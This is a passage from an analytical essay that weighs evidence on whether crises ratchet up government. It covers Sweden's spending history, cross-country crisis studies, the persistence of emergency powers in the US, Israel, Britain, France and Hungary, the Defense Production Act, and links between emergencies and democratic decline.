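The economist Tyler Cowen argues that most government growth would probably have happened without war. His main example is Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, but still acquired one of the largest governments in the developed world. He adds that many Western countries were already moving towards larger governments before 1914, and that government grew considerably in the 1970s after the relative calm of the 1960s.

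In his Econlib article on government growth, Higgs himself reprints figures that make the Swedish case look strong. The figures, from the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht, show government spending as a percentage of GDP.

| Year | Sweden | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 7.5 |
| 1920 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| 1937 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 19.7 |
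| 1960 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 27.0 |
| 1980 | 60.1 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 31.4 |

From 1913 to 1920, government spending as a share of GDP rose by 13.5 percentage points in Britain and 10.6 in France, but by only half a point in neutral Sweden, as one would expect if the war had pushed spending to a higher level in the countries that fought it. From 1937 to 1960, a period that includes the Second World War, Sweden's share rose by 14.5 points and Britain's by only 2.2. Britain's increase looks smaller because rearmament had already raised its share by 1937, but this does not explain Sweden's increase. Sweden's share rose by another 29 points between 1960 and 1980 without any war.

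The economist Bryan Caplan found Cowen's argument convincing until he looked at annual figures. He wrote on Econlib (2014) that Sweden's spending share jumped by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States. Sweden avoided the fighting but spent almost as much on staying out as other countries spent on taking part, so on this view it had a crisis too.

Cowen replied in the comments that the figures supported him, because the wartime jump did not move Sweden off its longer-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend itself became steeper in the 1930s and that spending did not fall all the way back after the war. Another reader pointed out that it was unclear where the steeper line should start. The same disagreement arises over British civil spending, where choosing a different starting year can make a ratchet appear or disappear.

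Caplan showed that neutral Sweden experienced the war as a fiscal emergency, but not that the emergency caused its government's later growth. Durevall and Henrekson found that the continuous expansion of the 1950s and 1960s obscured any sign of displacement from the Second World War. They found displacement in Sweden after the First World War, which the table does not show. Their figures for Sweden before 1914 lack transfer payments, so they had to scale the older series up to join it to the newer one. This may account for some of the difference from the table.

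Sweden therefore shows that government can grow very large without much war, but it doesn't rule out that wars can leave governments permanently larger. Don Boudreaux, an economist who also commented on Caplan's post, said he had never understood Higgs to mean that growth required crises. Higgs has long described trends and crises as affecting each other. The Swedish case seriously challenges only the claim that crises explain most government growth everywhere.

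Some crises in Sweden also led to smaller government by unsettling a status quo of high spending. The country's spending share peaked in 1982 and 1993, both times in connection with an economic crisis, and fell after each peak. Durevall and Henrekson note that by the mid-1970s many observers thought large government was discouraging work and investment, but that the share came down only after severe economic crises.

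Cowen's point about the 1970s is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a crisis. Higgs counts the social and political turbulence of the 1960s and early 1970s as one, and says it led to American health insurance for the elderly and many environmental rules. Cowen calls the 1960s relatively calm. A researcher who chooses the crises after seeing when government grew can make almost any period of growth fit the thesis.

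Gordon Tullock argues in Econlib's *Government Spending* that a ratchet cannot explain why government spending was stable for so long before 1929 or why it has grown steadily since 1953. Higgs can answer the first objection by saying that a ratchet needs favourable ideas, which he thinks the United States acquired only in the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century. That condition is reasonable, but it makes the explanation depend more on ideas and less on crises. The steady growth since 1953 is easier to explain by a trend than by a ratchet.

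Cowen (2021), in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, suggests that technology is one source of that trend. He argues that the technology large institutions need for communication and coordination arrived only in the late nineteenth century. This might also help explain why the ratchet became, in his view, much stronger in the twentieth century, since better communications would make it easier to fight a large war and to keep a large administration afterwards. He offers technology as only a partial explanation, and since it reached many countries at around the same time, it cannot easily explain why Sweden's government became so much larger than America's.

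### Financial crises across countries

There have been only two world wars but many financial crises. Young and Bologna's panel study, *Crises and Government* (2016), followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010, so no single country or episode decides the result. Using crisis dates from a list by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, they estimated how government changed over the five and ten years after a crisis. They also compared countries' changes over the whole period from 1970 to 2010.

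Most of the effects on the size and scope of government were statistically insignificant. In the clearest result, inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over ten years, contrary to the ratchet thesis. Countries that had spent more of the forty years in crisis did have weaker legal systems and property rights. This could be because crises damage legal protections, or because investors are more likely to flee countries where those protections are already weak.

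A statistically insignificant estimate doesn't show that an effect is small. Suppose a study estimates that a crisis raises the government's share of GDP by 1 point, with a margin of error of 2 points either way. The estimate is insignificant because the true effect could be zero, but it could also be a rise of 3 points, which would be a substantial ratchet. Young and Bologna's results count against a large and consistent effect, but they don't rule out one that is small or confined to certain countries.

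The results also varied between versions of the paper, although both cover the same 70 countries and the same years. In the working paper of the same name, Bologna and Young (2014) reported that banking crises appeared to go with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. Neither finding is in the 2016 abstract, which instead highlights the fall in regulation after inflation and currency crises. The general absence of a strong effect, which appears in both versions, is therefore more reliable than the result for any particular type of crisis.

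An average can also hide opposite responses, since the average change would be zero if half of all governments grew after a crisis and the other half shrank by the same amount. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) therefore separated governments by ideology. Across 69 countries from 1975 to 2015, they found that growth crises (periods of poor economic growth) caused larger increases in government size and regulation under left-wing governments.

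They then asked whether later governments with different views reversed these increases. This is a better test of a ratchet than the size of the first response, because a government with a different ideology has a reason to undo what the previous one did. They found some evidence that certain crisis policies tended to become permanent whoever governed next. Governments could shrink the public sector, but on average they did not clearly do so as an ideological reaction to earlier crisis measures.

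The published conclusion is again weaker than the draft's. In *And Yet It Grows*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2016) used data from 68 countries up to 2010 and reported "clear evidence" of ratchets in all policy areas. A 2017 version, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, attributes the growth under left-wing governments mainly to the state's own consumption and to transfers and subsidies. It reports that right-wing governments tended not to reverse the increases when they returned to power, and that cuts seemed possible only during long periods of economic growth.

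If cuts come during long periods of growth, a study that ends too early will make a slowly reversed increase look permanent. The ten-year horizon in Young and Bologna's study reduces this risk, and the effects they found were mostly insignificant. Their study does not directly contradict Bjørnskov and Rode's, since the two define a crisis differently and only Bjørnskov and Rode's main result depends on who was in power. But a crisis may move voters to the left by making them want more government. The government's ideology would then be partly a result of the crisis, and its separate effect would be hard to measure.

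All of these panels end before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* covers the pandemic's first two years, using a new count of regulatory restrictions in each American state. Restrictions grew by 0.41% from 2019 to 2020 and by 0.72% from 2020 to 2021. Democratic states accounted for most of the increase, and differences in population or household income did not explain the link between party and growth in restrictions.

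The difference between parties is consistent with Bjørnskov and Rode's finding, but the study's term "ratcheting" is premature. The pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures describe expansion, the second of Higgs's five stages. Testing for a ratchet would require following the same restrictions for several years after the emergency and comparing them with growth before 2020.

### What spending figures miss

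Higgs replies to his economist critics that spending figures don't measure the scope and power of government or the institutions and beliefs that a crisis leaves behind. He also objects to critics who reject the thesis because it doesn't fit every country in every period, since his claim is about the United States from the Progressive Era onwards.

Higgs's example in the 2008 blog post comes from Godfrey Hodgson's biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Hodgson writes that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious, educated Americans a taste for power and an attachment to government work. They returned to their law offices and universities with new contacts and attitudes, and several of Stimson's former colleagues later directed American policy in the Cold War. Higgs argues that no statistical series could reveal such a legacy.

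He is probably right that the effect would not show up as a break in spending, and the example believably shows how a war can influence policy long after it ends. But it does not show how large the effect was. A biography of Stimson naturally includes more about the people who stayed close to power than about those who returned to private life and lost interest. The Cold War would also have drawn able people into government whether or not they had served in the previous war.

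The reply also doesn't account for all the statistical evidence. Young and Bologna, and Bjørnskov and Rode, measured regulation as well as size, so they tested at least part of what Higgs means by scope. Young and Bologna found that regulation fell after certain crises, and Bjørnskov and Rode found that it rose more under left-wing governments. The results are therefore mixed on a measure that Higgs regards as important.

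The economist Warren Samuels makes a different criticism in *The Growth of Government* (1993), arguing that a particular ideological view of law and the economy drives Higgs's explanation. Such a view affects what counts as government growth. Higgs counts rent control as an expansion of government, but the state also acts when a court evicts a tenant who cannot pay a higher rent. Someone who counts both as uses of public power might conclude that rent control changed whom the state helped more than how much it intervened.

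That criticism applies strongly to any attempt to combine regulations into a single measure of state power, but less to spending, which researchers can measure in money whatever their politics. An easier way to test Higgs's claim about power is to record how long particular emergency laws and declarations remain in force.

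## How long do emergency laws and declarations last?

Some states of emergency last two weeks, and one has lasted since 1948. Emergency powers outlast a crisis when somebody keeps renewing them, when a legislature copies them into ordinary law, or when officials find a new use for an old statute. Duration alone does not prove a ratchet, because the danger may last as long as the power. The most useful cases are those where the original danger clearly ended but the power continued.

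### Renewal in the United States

In 1973 the US Senate formed a special committee on emergency powers. Little, a writer for History.com, reports that the committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. Franklin Roosevelt declared the oldest in 1933 to deal with a banking panic. Harry Truman declared another in 1950 during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon declared two more, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The declarations remained in force without renewal because the law gave them no end date.

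Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told Little that Congress began to re-examine executive power as abuses came to light, including Watergate, the bombing of Cambodia and COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme against domestic political groups. So Congress reclaimed the powers when it stopped trusting the people who held them, long after the emergencies had passed.

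The result was the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the four old emergencies after a two-year delay and set rules for new ones. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, a president must give public notice of an emergency, the declaration lapses after a year by default, and Congress has a procedure for ending it sooner. The powers that a declaration makes available are scattered through other laws. The Brennan Center has identified 136 such powers. One lets Coast Guard officials act as notaries. Others let a president take over radio stations, or suspend a ban on testing chemical and biological weapons on people without their knowledge.

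Under the 1976 Act, an emergency ends after one year unless the president renews it by publishing a short notice before the year is up. The person who holds the power therefore decides whether to keep it, and can renew it indefinitely unless Congress acts to end the emergency. With an ordinary sunset clause, the power ends unless the legislature votes to renew it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by simple majorities in both houses, without the president's signature. It lost that power as a result of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case that arose because the House of Representatives had overruled a decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. In 1985 Congress changed the emergency procedure to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, the support of 146 of the 435 representatives or 34 of the 100 senators is enough to sustain the veto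 and keep the emergency in force.

In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused to give him the amount he wanted, as the Brennan Center recounts. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41 to do the same. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it, but Trump was able to veto the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

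*Chadha* only partly explains why American emergencies last. In the Act's first forty years, including the seven before the ruling, Congress never voted to end an emergency. The Act also required each house to meet every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Congress mostly ignored this duty. For most of the Act's history nobody tried to use the original procedure, though it might have worked in 2019.

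The oldest emergency declared under the Act dates from November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. President Jimmy Carter's order blocked Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981. But according to PolicyRisk, a policy website, presidents have renewed the emergency every November for more than 45 years, and it still supports sanctions against Iran.

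Counts of the emergencies now in force disagree. PolicyRisk gives 43 for early 2026, while The Preamble's title gives 48. PolicyRisk misdescribes one of the 2025 orders, so its figure is less reliable, but the counts may also differ because the total changes whenever a president declares or ends an emergency. Even specialists have to judge what to include. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), a running list last updated in May 2026, originally left out a 2005 declaration about Hurricane Katrina because the declaration did not cite the Act. Both 43 and 48 are more than ten times the four emergencies that alarmed the Senate.

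That comparison overstates the growth of presidential power. PolicyRisk notes that nearly all of the current emergencies concern foreign policy or sanctions. Under a 1977 law, a president can impose most economic sanctions only during a declared emergency. A president who wants to keep the sanctions on Iran must keep declaring an emergency, even when there is no sense of crisis. If Congress had written a permanent sanctions law with its own limits, the government could do the same things without most of the 48 declared emergencies.

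Still, annual renewal has become routine, so a new declaration attracts less attention than it would if emergencies were rare. A president must name the statutory powers he intends to use, but can add others by a later order without declaring a new emergency.

### Israel, Egypt and Hungary

Israel has been in a state of emergency for 78 years, since it was founded in 1948. This is despite rules that, as Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes them, look stricter than the American ones. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has to renew the emergency each year, and the government's emergency regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them.

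Johnson reports two justifications for the renewals. One is that Israel has been constantly at war, which has some force, because few countries have fought so many wars since 1948. The other is that some existing directives are valid only during an emergency. If the Knesset let the emergency lapse, those directives would lapse too, including any that members consider necessary. Members are therefore voting on all these accumulated rules, even though the vote is nominally about the current danger. American sanctions raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

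Johnson adds that Israeli governments mostly use emergency mechanisms for issues unrelated to national security. This is better evidence of a ratchet than how long the emergency has lasted, because a continuing war does not explain such uses. Israel's Supreme Court has limited how governments use emergency regulations, but its rulings have not ended the emergency.

A state of emergency began in Egypt in October 1981, after soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept it in force throughout his nearly thirty years in power, and parliament periodically renewed it. It allowed the authorities to detain people without charge and to try civilians in special security courts. Parliament's approval was a weak check because Mubarak's party controlled the legislature and the emergency made opposition harder to organize. The emergency expired on 31 May 2012, more than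 a year after an uprising had removed Mubarak.

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary kept similar powers by changing the reason for them. It declared a "state of danger" over COVID-19 in March 2020, ended it that June, and declared another in November as infections rose. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger, and the government declared one over Ukraine. Parliament repeatedly extended this one, and it was still in force at the end of 2025. A list of declarations would show three separate emergencies, but the government could legislate by decree for all but five months between March 2020 and the end of 2025.

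Johnson argues that such cases arise because constitutions specify in detail who may declare an emergency and how, but much less about how it must end. This explanation fits the United States before 1976, but it fits Israel less well because the emergency there has an end date every year. A deadline does little to end an emergency if most legislators support the government, or if other laws would lapse when the emergency ended.

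### Temporary powers in permanent law

A power can also remain in force after the emergency formally ends. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people during the Irish Republican Army's campaign in Britain. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let ministers ban organizations and exclude suspects from Great Britain. It also let police arrest suspects without a warrant and hold them for 48 hours, and for up to five more days if a minister approved.

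The powers in the 1974 Act were to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament renewed them repeatedly and passed replacement Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000, which took effect in February 2001, made most of these powers permanent. By then the IRA had been on ceasefire for more than three years, and the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 had largely settled the conflict that prompted the 1974 Act. The 2000 Act also defined terrorism more broadly, to cover political, religious and ideological violence anywhere in the world.

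The power became permanent just as the original danger receded, which looks like strong support for the ratchet. But the permanent Act also gave suspects more protection than the temporary one had. Parliament dropped the power to exclude people from part of their own country, and it required a judge instead of a minister to approve longer detention. Britain did lose the regular vote, which had never ended the powers but had at least forced ministers to defend them in public.

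France made a similar change more quickly. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. It was supposed to last 12 days, but Parliament extended it repeatedly, and it lasted about sixty times that long, until 1 November 2017. Just before it expired, Parliament put several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. According to Johnson, these included restricting a person's movements without a warrant, closing places of worship, and setting up security perimeters.

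The French Parliament originally set the main 2017 provisions to expire at the end of 2020, though Johnson calls the 2017 provisions permanent. It extended the main ones to July 2021 and only then removed the time limit. The core powers therefore outlasted two sunset clauses, one on the emergency and one on its replacement.

Judges were supposed to provide a further check, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, affirmed that such measures required the strictest review. But Johnson cites an analysis of court decisions that found judges applied a lower standard to nearly half the measures. He also reports that the measures fell disproportionately on Muslims, which may help explain why a majority tolerated them for so long.

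In both countries an elected parliament openly decided to keep the powers, and it could have repealed them later. That is consistent with collective control, even if it is bad for the people whom the police restrict. But conversion removes an occasion for review, because opponents now need a majority to repeal the powers, whereas previously the government needed one to renew them. It also makes it harder to measure how long emergency powers last. A researcher who lists only formal states of emergency would record that France's ended in less than two years, and would find none in Britain.

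### A Korean War law and a gas pipeline

The Defense Production Act has lasted 76 years by acquiring new purposes. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could direct industry towards military production. The Act had seven parts, called titles. Congress quickly let several of them expire, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes. In 1953 the government lost its powers under the Act to requisition property, control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. Only Titles I, III and VII remain.

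The early history therefore supports people who doubt the ratchet. The powers that most annoyed businesses and workers disappeared within three years, just as most Second World War controls had. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the remaining powers, which are considerable. Title I allows the president to make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Title III allows him to expand an industry through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and several other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements among companies.

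The president generally does not have to declare an emergency to use any of these titles. He has to find that a measure serves the "national defense", a term that Congress and successive presidents have broadened. Congress designated energy as a strategic and critical material in 1980 and later extended the term to cover preparation for natural disasters. Schadlow writes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that governments have used the Act in hundreds of ways, some only loosely connected with defence.

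Recent presidents of both parties have added to the list. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to prioritize vaccine contracts and finance medical supplies. Biden also used it for munitions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and for clean energy technology. In his second term, Trump used it to increase mineral production in March 2025 and to expand natural gas capacity in April 2026. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes another determination, which declares petroleum production and refining essential to national defence and waives some of the Act's requirements for financing them. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was going to a pipeline that would carry natural gas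 from Pennsylvania to New York.

The Act is still used for its original purpose. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a presidential memo from June 2026 that invoked it to address munitions shortages during the war against Iran. But earlier that year, the defense secretary had threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic over its terms for military use, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* recounts.

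Spending under the Act has grown too. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic law. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion. The request includes $6.8 billion for the supply of critical chemicals and $5.6 billion, or 18%, for missile and munitions production.

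In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that the Act has gone from a tool for mobilizing industry in wartime to a general means for presidents to intervene in the economy. The list of uses supports his claim about scope, though some of the newer uses are easier to defend than others. An army needs fuel and minerals as well as shells, and a country that cannot make its own medical supplies is vulnerable in an epidemic. But almost any large industry can be defended on similar grounds, and if solar panels and gas pipelines both count as national defence, the phrase no longer limits a president much.

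It also makes the Act hard to repeal. Some members of Congress objected when Biden used it for clean energy, while others had complained that Trump was too slow to use it against COVID-19. Each party dislikes some of the other's uses but wants the law available for its own. In the return condition above, B, the value of keeping a power, rises each time someone finds a new purpose for it.

### What happened when the Act expired

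Unlike a national emergency, the Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause in the strict sense from the beginning. Most of the Act expires unless Congress votes to extend it. The legislative notes in PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* and later enactments show these recent extensions.

| Extension passed | New expiry date | Time added to the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 September 2019 | 5 years |
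| 2018 | 30 September 2025 | 6 years |
| November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | 4 months |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 8 months |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 10 weeks |

Congress missed the 30 September 2025 deadline to extend the Defense Production Act and did not pass an extension until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Most of the Act therefore lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. The sunset clause ended these powers as intended, but only because Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and they returned as soon as the shutdown ended.

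Four provisions are exempt from the sunset clause and would stay in force even if Congress never renewed the Act again. They include the government's review of foreign investment and the section on voluntary agreements that Trump invoked for munitions in June 2026.

The next deadline was 30 September 2026. This time Congress acted early, extending most of the Act's powers until 11 December 2026 in a bill that also kept the whole government funded. The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Trump signed it the next day, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

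The extension needed little attention. In the Congressional Record (GovInfo), it is a single sentence that replaces one date with another, between a clause on food aid and a clause on fees for chemical regulation. A member who wanted the Defense Production Act to lapse would have had to vote against funding the government. The large majorities are therefore weak evidence of how many members supported the Act, and even weaker evidence of how many had considered whether a president should use it for pipelines.

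In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let a president use the priority powers in Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would turn a standing power back into an emergency power, but the limit might be weaker than it seems, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature and dozens are already in force.

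The same bill would loosen other limits by raising the amount the Act's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion and removing a requirement for an act of Congress before certain projects above $50 million go ahead. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), written at the end of October, predicted that Congress would deal with its December deadlines through a large spending package, another short extension into early 2027, or a mix of the two.

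The sunset clause has given Congress opportunities to change the Act, and Congress took one in 1953. But the clause cannot make members use these opportunities. Recent extensions have become shorter, so deadlines come more often, but bundling the extensions with the budget leaves less room to debate each one.

### How unusual are the long emergencies?

Accounts of emergency powers cite the emergencies in Israel and Egypt, and the one behind the Iran sanctions, because they lasted so long. They rarely mention an emergency that a government declared after a flood and ended three weeks later. Anyone who learns from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how long emergencies usually last.

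A count of the emergencies in force on a given day has a similar bias. Suppose a government declares ten emergencies a year. Nine last a month each, and the tenth lasts twenty years. After twenty years, an average day has 0.75 short emergencies in force (9 × 1/12) and 20 long ones (1 × 20). About 96% of the emergencies in force are long, even though 90% of declarations ended within a month. The 43 or 48 American emergencies are this kind of count, so they do not show how long a typical declaration lasts.

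A fairer test looks at all declarations. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) assembled a dataset of 853 declarations and identified 115 (13.5%) as unlawful. In their book *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt explain that an emergency is unconstitutional if the government breaks the rules for declaring it, exceeds its powers while it lasts, or fails to end it after the constitution's maximum term.

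At most 115 of the 853 can therefore have run past a constitutional maximum, and the number is probably lower, because some of the 115 broke one of the other rules instead. So governments seldom extend an emergency in violation of a constitutional time limit. The share of emergencies that last a long time could still be higher than 13.5%, because some constitutions set no maximum, and an emergency can last thirty years without exceeding its term if the government renews it by the correct procedure.

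No well-established worldwide figure exists for the share of emergency declarations that last more than a year. Bjørnskov and colleagues classify declarations by whether they were lawful, which does not give that figure. The share is probably well below half, because many emergencies follow floods, storms and short outbreaks of unrest, but that is a guess.

In the same dataset, autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate the constitution. More surprisingly, emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. This may simply be because a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break. For example, a president who declares an emergency without the senate's consent acts unlawfully only if the country requires that consent.

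Nine out of ten constitutions provide for declaring an emergency, and *State of Emergency* reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency. These emergencies would make a good sample for measuring duration, because nearly all of them began within a few weeks of one another and in response to the same danger. A researcher could follow every one to its end instead of relying on those that later became notorious.

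Any such study would still miss part of the record. Bjørnskov and Voigt deliberately focus on constitutional provisions, but the American emergencies, the French one and the British terrorism laws all rest on statutes. A dataset of declarations also does not show when a power moves into ordinary law or acquires a new purpose. Such a dataset would make Hungary's emergencies look shorter than they were in practice. For these reasons, the datasets probably understate how long emergency powers last, even though the famous cases exaggerate the length of declarations.

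*State of Emergency* comes closer to the right question by examining how long a country takes to return to pre-emergency conditions, such as those for media freedom and civil liberties. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that the return takes longer where a declaration adds substantially more to the executive's power. The return condition predicts this, since a larger B makes a holder less willing to give up power. It may also be that countries that expect severe crises write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, and that recovery from severe crises takes longer regardless of what the constitution allows.

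## Do emergencies weaken democracy, or do weakening democracies declare emergencies?

Causation probably runs in both directions, and the available statistics don't show how much of the link runs in each. Democracies decline more often during states of emergency than at other times. But leaders who already want to escape the limits on their power have more reason than others to declare an emergency, so emergencies would be more common in declining democracies even if declaring one did no harm.

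Weakening here means autocratization, a substantial loss of democratic attributes such as fair elections, free media and a legislature that can restrain the government. The length of an emergency is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Israel, for example, has held competitive elections throughout its 78-year emergency.

### Seventy-five percent more likely

The most direct estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

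Lührmann and Rooney took their measure of decline from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from more than 3,000 country experts. They described an earlier version of the work in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few were sudden, such as military coups, but in most, elected rulers gradually removed the constraints on themselves. Lührmann and Rooney matched the cases to two datasets of declared emergencies and compared the risk of decline with and without an emergency, adjusting for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

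A relative increase means little without the starting risk. Sixty democracies observed in every year from 1974 to 2016 would give 2,580 country-years, and 54 declines among them would be about 2.1% a year. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because many countries were democracies for only part of the period. If the yearly risk without an emergency is 2%, a 75% increase raises it to 3.5%. In 1,000 country-years under emergency, we would then expect 35 declines instead of 20. Over ten continuous years of emergency, the chance of a decline would be about 30% instead of 18%.

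The estimate also differs between versions of the paper. Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) gave 59%, which would raise the same 2% risk to 3.2%. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the difference presumably comes from changes in the data or the model. The direction of the result is the same in both, but the exact percentage deserves less confidence.

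In the Good Authority article, Lührmann and Rooney add that when an emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy collapsed in 86% of cases. This figure mainly reflects how dangerous any substantial decline is, with or without an emergency. In V-Dem data from 1900 to 2019, 77 of 96 such episodes, or about 80%, ended in breakdown.

Experts may also lower a country's rating partly because they know it has declared an emergency, which by definition suspends some ordinary limits on government. Counting only substantial declines reduces this measurement problem, because a brief emergency after a flood should not change the ratings much.

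### Leaders who already wanted more power

A hypothetical example shows how much reverse causation could explain. Suppose that 10 of 100 democracies have leaders who intend to dismantle the limits on their power. Each of those 10 democracies has a 10% chance of declining this year, and each of the other 90 has a 1% chance. Emergencies have no effect on these chances. Half of the ambitious leaders declare an emergency, as do a fifth of the others.

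In total, 23 democracies have an emergency, and 5 of those have ambitious leaders. The average risk of decline is 3.0% among the 23 and 1.6% among the 77 without an emergency. Decline is therefore 87% more likely under an emergency, a larger increase than Lührmann and Rooney found, even though no emergency in the example weakened a democracy.

Poor or unequal countries may be more likely both to declare emergencies and to lose their democracies, and controlling for economic development and inequality removes much of that effect. But a rich, equal country can also elect a leader who wants to rule without limits, and no dataset records his intentions before he acts on them. Controlling for earlier changes in the quality of democracy would help account for leaders who had already begun to weaken it, but would miss those who begin with the emergency itself.

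The type of government may matter as well as the leader. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) suggests that established democracies and strong autocracies may be less likely to declare emergencies than states between the two. If so, comparing democracies with and without emergencies partly means comparing weak democracies with strong ones.

Lührmann and Rooney's 2019 title compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make the patient worse. Turkey fits the comparison well. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government used these powers to jail more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, fire more than 140,000 and close 1,500 civil groups. But Turkish democracy was already weakening. Dagan and Benvenisty (2026),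 in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, describe how Erdoğan's party had earlier placed loyalists in the police and the prosecution service, then tightened its hold on the media and the courts.

Turkey's decline began before the emergency, but the emergency changed what the government could do. While it was in force, the government restricted political activity and limited public debate, and Turkey adopted a new constitution that moved power from parliament to the president. Erdoğan has been able to govern by decree under that constitution since 2018, even though the emergency has ended. The government probably could not have carried out such large purges as quickly under ordinary law, though it might have reached a similar result more slowly.

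Dagan and Benvenisty compare Turkey with Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea. They selected countries that had been democracies for at least 15 consecutive years before their decline began. They identify three ways in which emergencies and autocratization combine:

- Governments use formal emergency powers.
- They use other extraordinary powers that do the same job without the name.
- They describe ordinary political aims as urgent necessities.

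Venezuela is an example of the second. In 2000, a temporary law passed on grounds of urgency transferred legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez, who issued 49 decrees. Hungary combined the first two. Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions early in its rule and created an additional emergency over migration through ordinary legislation. Because Lührmann and Rooney counted declared emergencies, their comparison group may include countries that used emergency powers without declaring an emergency, which would make emergencies look less harmful than they are.

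The five cases cannot show that emergencies raise the risk of decline, because Dagan and Benvenisty chose only countries that had declined. Testing that would require comparing them with countries that had not. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the report acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact and that a regime can change without one. The cases are more useful for showing the order of events. In Hungary and Turkey, leaders were already removing limits on their power before the emergencies that later helped them, which supports the idea that emergencies speed up decline more than the idea that they start it.

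### Crises that could cause both

A severe crisis could also both weaken democracy and lead to an emergency declaration, without the declaration itself doing any damage. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three routes from terrorist attacks to democratic decline: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that attacks do most of their damage through the last two. If so, a country that declared an emergency after a bombing and became less democratic over the next five years might have declined about as much without the declaration.

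Other crises have similar effects. *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) finds that the compounded effects of climate change reduce the quality of democracy. Disasters and weather shocks lead to unrest, and governments respond with repression. Researchers can control for whether a war, riot or disaster occurred, but recording that a riot occurred does not measure how much it frightened people. Even with these controls, more severe riots would still produce more emergencies and more repression.

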